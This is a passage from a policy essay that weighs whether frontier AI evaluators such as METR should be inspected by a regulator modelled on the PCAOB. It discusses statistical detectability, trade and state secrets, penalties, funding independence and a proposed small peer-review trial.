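Researchers would have even more trouble finding out whether inspection worked. Suppose evaluators across the industry publish 20 major assessments a year, 30 percent of them have unsupported conclusions, and inspection cuts that share to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about

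(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15² ≈ 118

assessments from before inspections began and another 118 from afterwards. At 20 a year, that is about six years of each. By then the evaluators would probably be using quite different methods, which would spoil the comparison.

Small numbers also have advantages. An inspector could read the file on every project METR did in a year, instead of 50 in 1,000. There would be no argument about which files to select, and METR would know that someone would read them all. Lessons should spread quickly through an organisation where the same few people work on many of the projects.

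### Trade secrets, state secrets and borders

China kept PCAOB inspectors out for more than a decade by treating some audit papers as possible state secrets. Inspectors of AI evaluators would face a similar obstacle inside the United States. Developers keep training details secret because competitors could use them, and some test results could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues expect a frontier testing body to produce findings that are national security assets and to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An inspector with access to every evaluator's files would be nearly as valuable a target.

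Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has spent more on security since. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). Inspectors would naturally examine such precautions, which are the AI equivalent of an audit firm's quality control, but inspection would also give more people access to confidential information.

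Foreign governments could also refuse inspectors access, as China did until the United States threatened a trading ban. The United States could threaten to ban a foreign developer's products from the American market, but this would put little pressure on a developer that lets anyone download its models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments from the start, which might make agreements among allies easier but would do little to secure access from rivals.

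### Penalties and the supply of evaluators

Unlike auditors of public companies, AI evaluators do not have to register, so an inspector could publish criticism of them but could not stop them from evaluating. Brundage and colleagues would let the "auditor of auditors" revoke accreditation, but losing accreditation would hurt an evaluator only if developers had to use accredited auditors. The accord asks its signatories to have an external auditor of some kind.

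The European Union's AI Act is a partial precedent. Verma and colleagues explain that under the Act, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems such as facial recognition. A government that designates an evaluator can also set conditions for keeping the designation. But the scheme is for high-risk uses of AI, not for assessing how fast a frontier developer is automating its own research.

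Strict penalties could also leave too few evaluators. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but their clients could turn to hundreds of others. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models in depth, and Nguyen and colleagues call people with the necessary skills the scarcest resource.

Inspection would burden small evaluators most. METR's Anthropic assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). If answering an inspector's questions took two more person-weeks, the work would increase by about 7 percent. For an evaluator that sent two people for six weeks, it would increase by 17 percent. Large consulting firms would cope easily because they are used to compliance work, so inspection might push developers towards the evaluators that handle paperwork best rather than those that run the best tests.

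Having experts inspect other evaluators' files would also leave fewer of them to test models, at least until universities and companies train more experts.

### Whether the inspector could resist pressure

An AI inspectorate would probably be more exposed to pressure than the PCAOB, which has struggled to stay independent of politics. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's fees, and none pays a large share of its budget. If the six companies in the accord split the cost of an AI inspectorate equally, any one of them could remove a sixth of the budget by stopping its payments.

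Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings. They suggest putting multiyear funding and access to models in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Congress could go further for an inspectorate by legislating a compulsory fee and guaranteed access to evaluators' files. Neither measure would protect the inspectorate from an administration that wanted it to do less, which critics fear has happened at the PCAOB.

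### The case for inspecting evaluators

The main alternative to inspection is publication. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge which evaluators are competent and companies cannot get away with hiring friendly ones. Where this is possible, it is probably better than inspection because it is cheaper, brings in more critics, and does not depend on one regulator staying honest.

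But Cotra wrote that in September, and in November METR published a report on one of the most important questions in AI without most of its best evidence. An inspector would be most useful where the evidence is most sensitive, because publication works least well there. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. An inspectorate would make such checks routine, and could do them without showing Anthropic's secrets to a congressional committee.

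The need for inspection will grow as the accord brings in more auditors. METR has a reputation to protect and publishes its conflicts of interest. A company that wants an easier audit could hire an auditor that does neither, and both auditors might report publicly that the controls were adequate. An inspector could help outsiders tell the two auditors apart, even without the power to punish.

Research on auditors also offers some encouragement. Foreign audit firms inspected by the PCAOB improved their work even for local clients whose files it had no right to open, which suggests that inspection can change how a firm works and not only what it shows to inspectors. Restatements also fell after inspectors criticised an audit, so at least some of the changes went beyond paperwork.

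### The case against

Those results come from a profession with stable methods, whereas the methods of AI evaluation change from year to year. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. An inspectorate writing its standards in 2025 might well have defined good work as thorough testing of the finished model. Evaluators would then have had a reason to perfect and document those tests, even though the dangerous behaviour was arising earlier in development.

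Standards also change slowly. The PCAOB, for example, relied for years on quality-control rules it had inherited. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. They want the new body to innovate as fast as private companies, but the PCAOB's record gives little reason to expect that of a regulator.

Its reports would also be too slow. In the PCAOB staff's sample timetable, the public report on an audit comes out about 18 months after the client's year-end. At that speed, the public would not learn until about May 2028 whether METR's assessment was sound. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the old rate, it would by then have made as much further progress as the old rate would have produced in three years.

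Defensive work could also do more harm in AI evaluation than in auditing. Accountants complain that inspectors have made them document too much, but audit tests are mostly well understood, whereas AI evaluators are still working out which tests are informative. Cotra would rather see evaluators investigate like scientists, inventing new ways to gather evidence, than verify claims from a list. An evaluator who expected to have to explain departures from standard procedure to an inspector might stop making them.

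These objections are strongest against detailed technical standards. They are much weaker against checks on honesty, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, because those checks change little when the tests change. A limited trial could show whether such checks are worthwhile. METR could let two or three experts from another evaluator, with no ties to Anthropic, read its full file under a confidentiality agreement. The experts could then publish a short verdict within a month or two. Brundage and colleagues already urge companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits.

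Such a trial would resemble the peer review that accountants used before 2002 and share some of its weaknesses, since AI evaluators know one another and may hope to work together. But peer review of auditors gave clients some useful information, and nobody would have to wait for Congress. Anthropic would have to agree to let the outsiders see what it had redacted. If it refused, the public would learn something about how much independent checking it was willing to accept.
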